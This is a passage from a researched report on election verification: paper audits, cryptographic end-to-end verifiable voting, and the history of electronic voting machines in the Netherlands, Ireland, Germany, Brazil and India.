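As Georgia's ban on the codes approached, one legislator warned that without a delay, counties might have to count every midterm vote by hand. The law that postponed the ban lets the state use the codes until January 2028 (Dukes, 2026, *Georgia election bill deadlines*). According to ABC News, it also requires a hand recount in races for eight statewide offices, but only when the race is one of the top two on the ballot and the margin is within half a percentage point. Races for Congress are excluded.

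Georgia's scanners still counted QR codes in November 2026, and that month's audit gave good evidence that the codes were accurate. People can't read QR codes, so the hand counters read the text printed on the ballots, and their count almost always matched the machines'. If the codes had often disagreed with the text, the audit would have shown different counts.

The same audit could not show that the text matched what voters had touched. Removing the barcodes wouldn't solve that problem, and Georgia may keep its touchscreens even after removing them (Groves, 2026, *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028*). The barcode dispute has received a lot of political attention, but misprinted text is the more serious weakness because no audit can find it.

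### Guarding the ballots

A paper record that was correct when the voter cast it can still become inaccurate later. The compliance audit that precedes a risk-limiting audit is meant to catch this, and Appel and Stark describe what it should include.

Checking the paper record starts with ballot accounting. Suppose a polling place receives 1,000 blank ballots and 640 people sign in to vote. At the end of the day, there are 640 ballots in the box, 12 spoiled ones and 348 unused ones, which add up to 1,000. If the box held 660 ballots, someone would have to explain the extra 20. As with the inventory for a risk-limiting audit, officials should count the physical sheets rather than rely on the voting system's figure.

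These sums can't detect a swap in which someone replaces 50 of Baker's ballots with 50 forged ones for Adams, because every total stays the same. Seals and custody logs are meant to prevent this. Workers close the ballot box with a numbered seal and write down the number, and whoever opens the box checks that the number matches and the seal is undamaged. At least two people should stay with the ballots whenever they are not locked up or under surveillance. Auditors then review the logs and the video from the storage room. Staff also need training to recognize signs that a seal has been tampered with.

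The compliance audit also covers eligibility. Auditors check the signatures on mailed ballots and whether officials counted the right provisional ballots, which people cast when their eligibility is in doubt. They also read the machines' event logs and any complaints from voters.

Georgia's 2020 election shows why ballot accounting matters. In the first machine count, officials failed to upload some memory cards that held votes, and they counted some ballots at least twice. In the machine recount, they counted some ballots at least three times. The published hand-count totals left out some votes that the counting teams had tallied. All three counts still showed Biden ahead. Scanning a ballot twice raises the machine's count above the number of sheets in the box, so a careful comparison of the two should catch the error before anyone certifies the result.

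Some places already carry out parts of a compliance audit when they finalize their results. Appel and Stark want states to require the full audit and publish the findings. Outsiders could then recheck the ballot accounting. The custody logs would be harder for them to check, because the people who write the logs often have access to the ballots.

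## Can voters check the count themselves with cryptography?

A voter who drops a paper ballot into a box has to trust other people to keep it there and count it. End-to-end verifiability replaces part of that trust with checks she can make at home. She gets a code that lets her find her vote on a public list, and anyone can confirm that the list adds up to the announced result. Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret key can read it, keeps the list from revealing how she voted.

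### The three checks

Suppose she chooses Adams on a touchscreen. The machine encrypts her vote and prints a tracking code, which is a short fingerprint of the encrypted vote. After the polls close, the election office posts every encrypted vote on a public bulletin board, usually a website that anyone can copy. Bernhard and colleagues define an end-to-end verifiable system as one that allows three checks:

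- Encrypted as intended: the voter can check that the machine encrypted a vote for Adams and not one for Baker.
- Recorded as sent: she can look up her tracking code and check that her encrypted vote is on the board, unchanged.
- Counted as recorded: anyone can check that the announced totals match the encrypted votes on the board.

The tracking code doesn't reveal the voter's choice, so she can't use it to sell her vote. She will probably need software for some of the checks, but the definition requires that she be free to choose whose software to use. If she distrusts the election office, she can use a program from her party.

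Everyone has to see the same board. If the office could show voters one list and auditors another, both groups might accept a false count. Some companies have proposed storing the list on a blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger Bitcoin uses. Rivest and Virza reply that it hardly matters whether officials or a blockchain host the list, as long as the public can read it and has reason to believe it is complete and accurate.

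The three checks also don't show who cast the votes on the board. A dishonest official could add encrypted votes on behalf of people who stayed home, and every real voter would still find her own. To prevent this, someone must also check the posted votes against the list of people who voted.

### Counting votes without reading them

Votes can be added up without anyone being able to read them. In a toy example, three people vote for Adams (1) or against him (0). The system hides each vote by adding a secret random number to it and posting only the last two digits of the sum.

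| Voter | Vote | Secret number | Posted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 52 | 53 |
| Second | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Third | 1 | 80 | 81 |

Anyone can add the posted numbers and get 151, which ends in 51. The secret numbers add up to 149, which ends in 49. A person who knows only the 49 can subtract it from 51 and learn that Adams got 2 votes, but not who cast them.

Real systems use much stronger mathematics, but the principle is similar. Anyone can combine the encrypted votes into a single encrypted total. Several officials, called trustees, then use their shares of the secret key to decrypt only that total. The key could also decrypt a single person's vote, so designers divide it among people who are unlikely to conspire.

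Someone might cheat by encrypting 50 instead of 1. To prevent this, each encrypted vote can include a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it shows that the encrypted number is 0 or 1 without revealing which. The trustees also publish a zero-knowledge proof that they decrypted the total correctly. Rivest and Virza note that observers can check such proofs without trusting the computer that produced them.

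Other systems shuffle the votes before revealing them. One way to prove that the shuffling changed no votes is to shuffle them twice, producing a middle list and a final list. A random draw then determines whether the system must reveal how it did the first shuffle or the second. It never reveals both, because together they would connect ballots to votes. A system that changed a vote must have done so in one of the two shuffles, so the draw exposes it half the time. With 20 separate pairs of shuffles, a false count has about one chance in a million of going undetected.

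### Challenging the machine

The hardest thing to check is whether the machine encrypted the right vote, because the voter can't read the result. The cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed a solution in 2006, now known as the Benaloh challenge:

1. The voter chooses Adams, and the machine encrypts the vote and prints its tracking code. It can't change the encrypted vote after this without changing the code.
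2. The voter decides whether to cast the vote or challenge the machine.
3. If she challenges it, the machine has to reveal the random numbers it used. With these, she or anyone else can confirm on another device that the encrypted vote was for Adams.
4. The challenged vote is now readable, so it can't count. She votes again, and may challenge again.

The machine has to commit itself before the voter reveals whether she will challenge it. Suppose it misrecords 100 votes and each voter has a 2 percent chance of challenging. Each misrecorded vote then has a 98 percent chance of going unchallenged, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The table gives the machine's chance of escaping detection in other cases.

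| Votes the machine cheats on | 1% of voters challenge | 2% challenge | 5% challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | under 0.01% |

The size of the electorate doesn't appear in the calculation. A large election is easier to protect because a cheat usually has to change more votes to change the winner. A machine that had to cheat on 6,000 votes would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of escaping detection, even if just one voter in a thousand issued a challenge.

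These figures assume that the machine can't guess who will challenge it. If only young people with technical jobs issued challenges, the machine could cheat everyone else. The figures also assume that challengers finish the check and report what they find. Even then, a single report might not persuade anyone. If the machine reveals a vote for Baker and the voter insists she touched Adams, officials again can't tell fraud from a voter's mistake. Bernhard and colleagues listed how to prove this kind of error as an open problem. Because a challenged vote isn't counted, a party observer could get better evidence by making a choice in front of witnesses and then challenging the machine.

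### Takoma Park

On November 3, 2009, Takoma Park, Maryland, became the first city to use an end-to-end verifiable system in a binding government election. The system, called Scantegrity II, adds cryptographic checks to ordinary paper ballots and optical scanners. Voters filled in ovals with a special pen, which made a code appear inside each one. They could copy down the codes and look them up online later. The codes were different on every ballot, so they didn't reveal the voter's choices to anyone else.

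A voter couldn't tell whether the code printed for Adams was the one the system would count for Adams. So an independent auditor picked about 50 ballots at random during the day, exposed all their codes, and kept copies. After the election, she compared them with the records the system had committed to in advance, and they matched. If 5 percent of the ballots had been misprinted, her sample would have had about an 8 percent chance of missing all of them.

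Two outside cryptographers, including Ben Adida, who later co-founded VotingWorks, each wrote their own programs to check the count. Both confirmed that the published proofs were correct and posted their programs so that others could repeat the work.

The city had tried the system in a mock election that April. Sherman (2009), in *Scantegrity II Mock Election at Takoma Park*, reported that 31 percent of those voters checked their votes online. In the real election, about 66 of the 1,728 voters, almost 4 percent, checked before the deadline for complaints. The mock election's voters had come to try something new. On Election Day, quite a few people didn't realize they could check their votes or that they needed to copy down the codes, despite instructions on posters and on the ballot.

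Even so, 66 checks were probably enough to detect fraud that changed the winner. The mayor won by 336 votes, so a cheat would have had to switch about 170 votes, or roughly one ballot in ten. If the cheat chose those ballots without knowing who would check, the chance that none of the 66 checked ballots was among them is about 0.1 percent. This assumes that every voter who found a wrong code would have complained.

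One voter complained that the website displayed an 8 where he had copied down a 0. The researchers were confident that the website was right because the auditors had verified the codes, but the voter said a less trusting person would take the mismatch as proof of a changed vote. Printed receipts would avoid copying errors but would also create another opportunity for cheating, through the printer.

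A hand count two days later added 48 votes to the scanners' totals for mayor, because some voters had marked their ballots outside the ovals. The cryptographic proofs were correct, but they covered only marks that the scanners had read. The 48 votes didn't affect who won.

Most of the 271 voters who filled out a survey as they left expressed confidence in the system, and the option to check online increased their confidence in the result. Voters who praised the system generally liked the idea of checking but didn't understand in detail why it worked. Takoma Park used Scantegrity again in 2011.

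### ElectionGuard and Estonia

Microsoft's ElectionGuard is free software that lets a manufacturer add these checks to its own voting machines. It was first tried in a public election in Fulton, Wisconsin, in February 2020, where the official result still came from a hand count of paper ballots. Rivest reports that California, Idaho, Utah and Maryland have used it too. He calls end-to-end verifiable systems "heavily cryptographic; complex," but thinks they look viable and may be desirable in the long term. He particularly likes hybrids that also keep a paper ballot, so that officials can run a risk-limiting audit on the paper while outsiders check the electronic records.

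Officials can still count the paper ballots if the cryptography fails, and auditing those ballots may detect a false result even if too few voters look up their codes. Rivest and Virza suggest that when the paper and cryptographic records show different winners, the paper should usually decide the result unless there is evidence that it is damaged or incomplete.

Estonia has no such paper for its online votes. It has allowed internet voting since 2005, and about half its voters voted online in the 2023 parliamentary election. Since 2013, voters have been able to use a phone to check that the server received the right vote. In the first few elections with this option, only around 4 percent of online voters used it.

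Drew Springall, Alex Halderman and colleagues observed Estonia's 2013 local elections and rebuilt the voting system in a laboratory. According to Rivest and Virza, the team concluded that the system had many security vulnerabilities and was not end-to-end verifiable. Voters could use a phone to check that their vote had arrived, but not that the final count was right, so the public still had to trust the officials and computers that did the counting. Estonia's election authorities disputed that the attacks were practical. They later added mathematical proofs of the count that auditors can check.

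Voting at home is also harder to protect than voting at a polling place. The voter's own computer might be infected, and a relative or employer might be watching. A verifiable count eliminates neither problem. Adida made the risk of coercion explicit in Helios, his widely used internet voting system, by including a "Coerce Me" button. Rivest considers internet voting for public elections years away at best.

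### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional society for academic cryptographers, has used Helios to elect its board every year since 2010, but in 2025 it couldn't read the result.

Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that voting for three IACR directors and four officers ran from October 17 to November 16. Three trustees each held a share of the secret key, and decrypting the totals required all three shares, so no two trustees could conspire to read people's votes. Two trustees supplied their shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his. IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake," canceled the election and started a new one on November 21. Yung resigned as a trustee.

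There was no sign that anyone had changed a vote. The encrypted votes were still on the board, where any member could see that one trustee's part was missing. The encryption that kept the votes secret also prevented anyone from counting them without that part. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, cites the case as evidence that a cryptographically sound system can still fail for operational reasons. Such a system can guarantee that any announced result will be correct without guaranteeing that there will be one. Basel-Stadt's faulty USB sticks caused the same kind of failure.

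For the new election, IACR decided that any two of the three trustees would be enough. If each trustee independently has a 1 percent chance of losing their key, an election that needs all three keys fails about 3 percent of the time, while one that needs only two fails about 0.03 percent of the time. However, two trustees can now conspire to read votes, which the old rule was designed to prevent.

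In the comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one reader made this objection and another suggested requiring three of five trustees. Reading votes would then take three conspirators and blocking the count would take three lost keys, which is better on both measures, but it would also mean finding five reliable people. The same discussion quotes Adida telling The New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers."

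Takoma Park had prepared for this in 2009. Any two of its four trustees could produce the count, and the researchers warned them that if too few passwords were available, the city would have to count its paper ballots by hand. The cryptographers had no paper ballots, so they had to ask everybody to vote again.

Helios allows an election to have only one trustee. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source software project, listed just one for its October 2026 committee election. That may be acceptable for a software committee, but in a government election one person could then read every vote or lose the only key.

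### Can citizens follow the mathematics?

Many people object to end-to-end verifiability because ordinary voters can't understand the proofs. American election experts interviewed by Haney, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) worried that the public would see these systems as a "black box." One expert described a voter who expects to see her ballot and instead gets a "string of codes." Gat (2026), in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, draws on that study and argues that a voter who needs software to check a proof has only moved her trust from one program to another. He also cites a 2009 ruling by Germany's constitutional court that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge.

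A defender can reply that voters don't need to understand the proof, because any expert can check it. A Republican can rely on a Republican cryptographer, and one competent critic is enough to expose a false count. This improves on trusting whichever laboratory the vendor hired. But it helps only people who know of an expert they trust, and if experts reach different conclusions, they have to be able to explain why.

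Experts also have to make assumptions, usually that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve. Bernhard and colleagues warned that a voting system relying on an invalid cryptographic assumption can't produce convincing evidence. Quantum computers are the best-known threat to these assumptions. A powerful enough one could break several widely used kinds of encryption. In August 2024, the federal standards agency NIST published its first standards designed to resist such an attack.

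### A scheme without cryptographic proofs

Rivest had already shown that a verifiable election is possible without encryption. In his ThreeBallot design, each voter fills in three ballots, marking her favorite candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one. She takes home a copy of one ballot, which doesn't reveal her choice, and checks that it appears on the public list of ballots. Rivest and Virza describe it as a teaching example, because few voters would put up with such a complicated ballot.

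Gat proposes something simpler for national elections. He wants people to be able to check the result even if all the software they use is dishonest. A voter would do the following:

1. In the booth, a transparent lottery machine draws a long random number, which stays in view. Suppose it ends in 471.
2. She chooses Adams on a touchscreen. The machine marks a paper ballot for Adams and prints a separate receipt.
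3. The receipt has one number beside each candidate. Her own number is beside Adams, and the number beside Baker belongs to an earlier voter who chose Baker.
4. She checks both papers, puts the ballot in a sealed box and takes the receipt home.
5. After the election, officials publish every number with the candidate its owner chose. She checks that her number is listed under Adams.

Someone who sees only a voter's receipt can't tell which number is hers, because every number on it belongs to a real vote. To make hand checking possible, officials divide the list into groups of about 5,000 votes, sorted by candidate. A citizen can print one group and count it, then add up the group totals to check that they match the national total. Officials also carry out a risk-limiting audit of the paper ballots.

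The lottery machine addresses a known attack on some versions of Helios and similar systems, in which rigged software gives the same code to two people who vote alike. Both find their code on the board, but that code marks only one vote, and the software can replace the other with a false one. Software can't choose which balls drop out of a lottery machine that hasn't been rigged. Someone who rigged the machine too would have to guess how people would vote, and wrong guesses would appear on the list as the same number under two candidates.

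The scheme is easier to understand than encrypted counting, but nobody has tried it in an election. Gat expects voters to notice immediately if the machine marks the wrong candidate or prints the wrong number. The Michigan experiment with ballot-marking devices makes that doubtful, since few people reported an altered printout unless prompted. In Gat's scheme, voters would have to check both a ballot and a number that might be 12 digits long.

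One of Gat's calculations is also too optimistic. He imagines that Adams beats Baker by 51 to 49 percent among 10 million voters, and that an attacker controls the voting system and every citizen's phone and computer. The attacker knows of 100,000 Adams voters who won't check their votes, and switches 200,000 votes in all. Gat finds that if 1,000 careful people check printed lists, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least ten of them will catch a changed vote. But Adams leads by only 200,000 votes, and each switch changes the margin by two, so the attacker needs to switch just over 100,000. Nearly all of these could be votes that won't be checked by their owners. The 1,000 checkers would then almost certainly notice nothing, and the paper audit would be the main protection.

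The scheme knowingly gives up some of the protection against vote buying and intimidation. The voting system's records show which number on each receipt was new, so an official with access to those records who sees a voter's receipt can learn how she voted. A person who collects many receipts can also narrow down how people voted. For example, if two neighbors' receipts have the same number beside Baker, at most one of them voted for him.

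Because the number appears before the voter chooses, a bully could also order her to vote for Adams if it is even and for Baker if it is odd. A receipt with an odd number beside Adams and an even one beside Baker would prove that she had disobeyed. Gat still put the number first, because the machine could more easily cheat with it if she had already entered her choice.

He defends the compromise by arguing that perfect protection no longer exists, since people can vote by mail or film themselves in the booth. He adds that a large vote-buying operation would attract attention, and officials could then switch to ordinary paper voting. The argument is weaker for a wife whose husband demands to see her receipt and has a friend in the election office. There would be no large operation for officials to notice, and she would be safer with a paper ballot and no receipt.

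## What happened when countries opened their machines to inspection?

The Netherlands, Ireland and Germany all gave up the same make of electronic voting machine between 2007 and 2009. Brazil and India kept their own machines, although independent experts had found serious weaknesses in both.

| Country | Who could examine the machines | Paper record of each vote | Voting method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
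| Netherlands | One test institute, until campaigners obtained machines | No | Paper, counted by hand |
| Ireland | An independent commission | No | Paper, counted by hand |
| Germany | The national measurement institute | No | Paper, counted by hand |
| Brazil | Parties, public bodies, universities and approved testers | No | Electronic machines |
| India | The manufacturers and the election authority's advisers | Yes | Electronic machines with a paper trail |

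### The Netherlands

The Dutch government promoted electronic voting from 1994, and towns liked the quick results. Most used a direct-recording machine from the Dutch company Nedap, with a button for each candidate and no paper trail. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) reports that only the test institute, TNO, could see the source code, and that its reports were secret. Attempts to get the code under the freedom of information law failed because it belonged to the manufacturer. The technical rules of 1997 required a failure rate of one in a million for stored votes but did not mention recounts. They also set no criteria for the software that added up the machines' totals, and in 1999 some local authorities reportedly used their own programs.

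In 2006 Rop Gonggrijp founded a campaign called "We don't trust voting computers." It borrowed one Nedap machine from a town and bought two from another. About 90 percent of Dutch voters used this model. In *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, Gonggrijp and Hengeveld describe about a month's work without the source code or the manufacturer's consent. They found that anyone with brief access to a machine before an election could take almost undetectable control of its results. The same key opened all 8,000 machines. Radio signals from the machine could also reveal something about a person's vote from several meters away.

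Jan Groenendaal, whose company sold the machine together with Nedap, had written that he would like to see it play chess. The campaigners programmed it to do so, to show that the machine was an ordinary computer and could also run a program that miscounts votes.

This should not have surprised the Dutch government. In 2004, an Irish commission had described the danger of someone replacing the machine's program, but the Dutch minister told parliament that the Irish situation was fundamentally different. The one difference was that the Irish machines had paper seals protecting the electronics, which the Dutch machines lacked.

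The campaigners presented their results on national television on October 4, 2006, seven weeks before a general election. The minister had the program chips replaced and the machines sealed, and asked the intelligence agency to investigate the radio signals. The agency found a much worse leak in touchscreen machines from another supplier, Sdu. Their signals might have let someone outside the polling station reconstruct the whole screen. The minister suspended the Sdu machines three weeks before the election. They served about 10 percent of voters, including Amsterdam's.

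The campaign had mainly complained that nobody could check the count, but the first machines were withdrawn over ballot secrecy. Dutch election law explicitly required a secret ballot but contained little about verification, so a breach of secrecy gave the minister firmer legal ground for withdrawing them. The ministry still defended the remaining machines, partly by arguing that a few votes make little difference under proportional representation. This argument was poor because dishonest software on many machines could move far more than a few votes.

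Two commissions then examined the matter. The first, in its report *Stemmachines, een verweesd dossier* ("Voting Machines, an Orphaned File"), found that the government had too little expertise and relied too much on outside parties. It also questioned TNO's role as both designer and tester. The second, which included Jacobs, recommended machines that would print a ballot for the voter to check and put in a box. It rejected an American-style paper trail because the paper and electronic records might disagree.

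In October 2007 the government withdrew the rules that allowed voting machines. It also dropped the proposed ballot printer, because a prototype with enough shielding to block radio signals weighed almost 100 kilograms and testing thousands of such machines one by one looked unmanageable. In May 2008 the government chose paper ballots counted by hand.

In 2026, the Dutch were still voting on paper ballots so large that the earlier commission had not seriously considered feeding them into a scanner. On November 2, 2026, the government published a draft law for a smaller ballot, which it wants all voters to use from the 2029 European elections, according to Rijksoverheid's *Wetsvoorstel nieuw stembiljet in consultatie* (2026). Trials in 11 municipalities went well, although slightly more votes were invalid. The smaller ballot should speed up counting and would remove one obstacle to scanners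 if a later government wanted them.

### Ireland

Ireland tried Nedap machines in three constituencies in 2002 and then bought 7,500 for the whole country. Irish voters rank candidates, so a hand count can take days, and the machines were meant to give a result on election night. Opponents objected to the security risks and the lack of a paper record to verify the result, according to The Irish Times' *Rise and fall of Irish e-voting*. The government appointed a commission led by a judge, Matthew Smith.

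In April 2004 the commission reported that it could not verify the system's accuracy and secrecy in the time available, according to The Irish Times' *Ten-year saga with huge cost to taxpayer*. That was enough for the government to postpone the machines' introduction, planned for that June, even without proof that they would miscount.

The Irish Times' *Commission on Electronic Voting* lists the main findings of the commission's final report of July 2006. The commission found that the machines were of good quality and said it could recommend them after minor improvements and extensive further testing. It could not recommend the software that managed the election and counted the votes. Magill's *The embarrassment of eVoting* reported that someone could manipulate the counting program to change the outcome, and that in tests the program sometimes eliminated the wrong candidate.

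Less than three months later, the Dutch campaigners published their attack on a very similar machine. The two competent groups reached different conclusions, probably because they asked different questions. The commission considered whether modifications and procedures could make the machine good enough, while the campaigners asked whether voters would know if it gave a false result.

In 2006 the prime minister, Bertie Ahern, warned that Ireland would be a laughing stock "with our stupid oul pencils," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pencils, not pixels*. His successor's government abandoned the machines in April 2009, and Irish voters still use pencils. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Termination of major ICT projects* puts the cost of buying and developing the system at €51.3 million. Storage cost millions more. In 2012 the state sold the machines for €70,000, according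 to EDRi, a digital rights network.

### Germany's constitutional test

About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. Germany's national measurement institute had tested sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Two voters challenged the election, and on March 3, 2009, the constitutional court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional.

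The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) does not rest on any flaw in the machines. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, an election transfers power from the people to parliament. The people must be able to satisfy themselves that the transfer was lawful, and it is not enough that the government has a duty to run elections properly.
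2. Every essential step of an election must therefore be open to public checking, unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception.
3. In a republic, elections are the concern of all citizens, so each citizen must be able to check these steps reliably without special knowledge.
4. A voter must then be able to verify that the machine recorded her vote correctly, at least as a basis for a later recount. A machine that keeps votes only in electronic memory makes this impossible.

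The court added that computers need stricter precautions than paper ballots because one faulty or rigged program can affect every machine that runs it. Large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

It then rejected the usual substitutes for a public check. Comparing the number of votes with the number of voters shows only that the machine processed the right number of votes. Reading the memory a second time repeats any error in it. Seals, guards, official tests and criminal penalties can't replace a public check. Publishing the source code doesn't help much, since only specialists can evaluate it, and they do so long before the vote.

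The benefits the ministry cited did not outweigh this loss. Machines may keep voters from spoiling ballots by accident, but machines that keep a paper record can do that too. Secrecy protects voters as they mark their choices and doesn't justify hiding the count. The constitution doesn't require a fast result, and Germany usually had a preliminary one within hours anyway.

The court allowed one exception, for postal voting, because it helps more people take part. This is a weakness in the ruling, because a postal voter can't watch what happens to her ballot before the count, and more than a third of German voters voted by mail in 2025.

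The court let the 2005 result stand, although the machines were unfit for an election. It saw no indication that they had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated them, and it gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in office.

### Could an electronic system pass?

The ruling still allowed electronic voting, and the court named systems that might pass. One was a scanner that counts ballots voters have marked themselves. Another was a machine that prints each vote for the voter to check and keeps the paper for a recount. The court's test was whether voters can check, so a machine with a paper trail might pass even if nobody looks at the paper.

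A ballot-marking device is harder to verify when votes are counted from its QR codes, and verifying it would require at least a hand count of the printed text.

Gat reads the ruling as disqualifying systems that depend on complex cryptography. This reading is probably right for a system whose only record is encrypted, but it goes slightly further than the court did, because the judges expressly left open whether other technical methods could satisfy them. A cryptographic system that also kept readable paper ballots could pass because of those ballots.

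It is also unclear whether risk-limiting audits would satisfy the court, because a citizen needs some statistics to understand why checking a few hundred ballots is enough. The court did not discuss sampling. A right to demand a full hand count would remove most of the doubt.

Citizens must rely on other people to check both paper and machine elections, but far more people are able to check a paper one. A voter can watch the hand count in one polling station and must rely on others for tens of thousands more. Any adult with decent eyesight can watch a count, so she can send a friend or her party can send a member, and she can choose any polling station she likes. Very few people can examine a voting machine's chip, and she would have to find one she trusted.

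Germany has used paper ballots in every federal election since 2009. The Dutch had already returned to paper, and Jacobs and Pieters write that they took the German ruling as confirmation that they had been right.

### Brazil

Brazil introduced electronic voting machines in 1996 and has used them everywhere since 2000. The machines keep no paper record of individual votes. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) develops the system, runs the elections and judges disputes about them.

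Starting a year before the election, the court lets many outsiders read the source code on its premises, including political parties, the bar association, federal police, prosecutors and universities. Officials then digitally sign the finished programs and seal them at a public ceremony. On October 3, 2026, the day before the first round of the general election, the court checked that the programs in use were the ones it had signed and sealed, according to Portal iG's *TSE faz teste final de sistemas e emite zerézima* (2026). It also printed a report called the *zerézima*, which shows that the system starts with no votes.

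Since 2009 the court has also held public security tests, in which approved participants attack the system for a few days. In 2012 a team led by the computer scientist Diego Aranha showed that it could recover the order in which people had voted, which endangered the secret ballot. In 2017 a team that included Aranha ran its own code on a machine and changed text on the voter's screen. The team was working toward altering votes when its time ran out. The court said it had fixed the flaws, and it invited participants back to check.

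These results are as serious as what the Dutch campaigners found, and the court deserves credit for letting people find them. But the court sets the rules and the timetable, and it gives those people only a few days, which is less time than a real attacker would have.

Brazil runs a version of parallel testing called the integrity test on election day. Officials draw machines by lot shortly before the vote, enter votes from hand-filled paper ballots and compare the machines' totals with the paper ballots, as TSE's *Como funciona o Teste de Integridade* (2026) explains. In 2026 the federal audit court, which is separate from the electoral court, announced it would observe the tests, according to Band's *TCU acompanha teste de integridade das urnas eletrônicas antes do 1º turno* (2026).

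The sample is big enough that it would likely include rigged machines if fraud had decided a national race. In the 2022 runoff, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat President Jair Bolsonaro by about 2.1 million votes, so a cheat would have had to switch about 1.07 million to reverse the result. If dishonest software switched 50 of the roughly 250 votes on an average machine, it would have to run on about 21,000 machines, or 4.5 percent of the total. A random sample of 640 machines, roughly the number tested that year, would include about 29 of them.

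However, the test is reliable only if the machine cannot detect it. A rigged machine might be programmed to count correctly during a test, just as Volkswagen's engines were programmed to run cleanly during emissions tests. Most Brazilian voters unlock the machine with a fingerprint, but test votes are normally cast without one, which could reveal the test. In 2022 the court tried to address this at a few dozen sites by asking real voters to unlock the test machines. This made the test more convincing, though it still could not show what the other machines did.

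Nobody in Brazil can check afterward whether each voting machine recorded its votes correctly, but Brazilians can check the rest of the process unusually well. When voting ends, each machine prints its totals. Officials post the printout at the polling place, and the electoral court publishes the same totals online. Parties can photograph the printouts and add them up, so any fraud in the central computers would leave a mismatch that thousands of people could find.

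### The 2022 dispute

Bolsonaro had attacked the machines for years and wanted a printed vote. Congress had passed laws requiring one, but in 2018 the Supreme Court blocked the most recent law, mainly because it thought printers would endanger ballot secrecy. In August 2021 a constitutional amendment for printed votes failed in the lower house, where it got 229 of the 308 votes it needed.

After Bolsonaro lost, the defense ministry reported that its own inspection had compared polling-place printouts with the published totals and found no fraud. It also complained of limited access to the code and said its checks could not rule out malicious software. That was true, but almost no inspection of a paperless machine could rule it out.

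On November 22 Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the court to throw out the votes from about 280,000 older machines, well over half the total. It cited a real bug that made these machines write the same identification number in their activity logs. Outside experts answered that officials could identify each machine in other ways and that the bug did not affect votes. The court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, told the party to include the first round in its complaint, since voters had used the same machines to elect many of its members of Congress. The party declined. Moraes dismissed the case the next day and fined the party's coalition 22.9 million reais for litigating in bad faith.

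The complaint was weak, and it looked weaker because the party challenged only the round it had lost. But the court had no ballots to recount, so it could answer only with arguments about software, logs and tests. The judge who dismissed the complaint also led the body that had run the election, so the dismissal was unlikely to persuade people who already distrusted that body. On January 8, 2023, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed the Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

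Brazil used the same kind of machine in October 2026. The court's president reported no sign of foreign interference and said officials had replaced 1,121 machines, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Presidente do TSE diz não ter sinais de interferência estrangeira*. That is well under 1 percent of the machines in use. Visible breakdowns are a nuisance, but critics fear a different kind of failure.

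### India's machines and the 2010 study

India has used electronic voting machines in every national election since 2004. Two state-owned companies make them. The machines have no internet, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi connection, as the chief election commissioner repeated in August 2026 (*Indian EVMs Not Connected to Internet, Bluetooth or Wi-Fi*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This rules out an attack over the internet, but not one by somebody with physical access to the machines.

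In 2010 the Indian engineer Hari Prasad, Alex Halderman, the Dutch campaigner Rop Gonggrijp and five colleagues published a study of an Indian voting machine that an anonymous source had given them. They showed that a person with physical access could change its stored votes or the totals it displayed. The Election Commission replied that its seals and procedures prevented such access. Police arrested Prasad that August. He refused to name the source and spent about a week in custody.

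In June 2017, the commission invited political parties to try tampering with its machines, but it did not let them alter the hardware, a step the 2010 attacks had required. Only two parties came, and neither tried to tamper with a machine.

Before each election, the manufacturers' engineers check the machines for faults and hold a mock poll in front of party representatives, according to The Pioneer's *As EC prepares for assembly polls, UP, Goa initiate first level checks* (2026). The parties can see that a machine counts a few test votes properly, but they can't read its code. In 2023 the Supreme Court dismissed a petition for an independent audit of the code.

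### India's paper slips

Unlike Brazil, India has added a paper trail to its voting machines. In 2013 its Supreme Court called a paper trail indispensable to free and fair elections, and by 2019 every polling station had one. A printer shows the voter a slip with the candidate's name and symbol behind a window for about seven seconds, and the slip then drops into a sealed box.

A voter who sees the wrong name on the printed slip can complain, and officials then let her cast a test vote in front of witnesses. If the test slip is correct, she can face prosecution for making a false statement. A machine that misprinted only occasionally would probably pass the test, so an honest voter who complains risks prosecution.

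In 2019 India's opposition parties asked for a count of half the paper slips. The Supreme Court instead raised the sample from one polling station to five in each assembly segment, the area that elects one member of a state legislature. Nationwide, that is about 20,000 of roughly a million machines, a sample that would almost certainly expose any widespread fraud.

A single seat has much less protection. Suppose a segment has 250 polling stations and someone has tampered with the machines in 25 of them. A random draw of five stations has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of those 25. The sample stays at five however close the race is, so India's check is a fixed-size audit, not a risk-limiting one. If the slips and the machine disagree, officials use the slip count for that station.

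The commission told the Supreme Court in 2024 that officials had compared more than 40 million slips with the machine counts and found no vote moved from one candidate to another. One known mismatch came from mock votes that staff had forgotten to clear. This is good evidence that the machines and printers agree, and Brazil has no comparable evidence.

### The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling and the checks since

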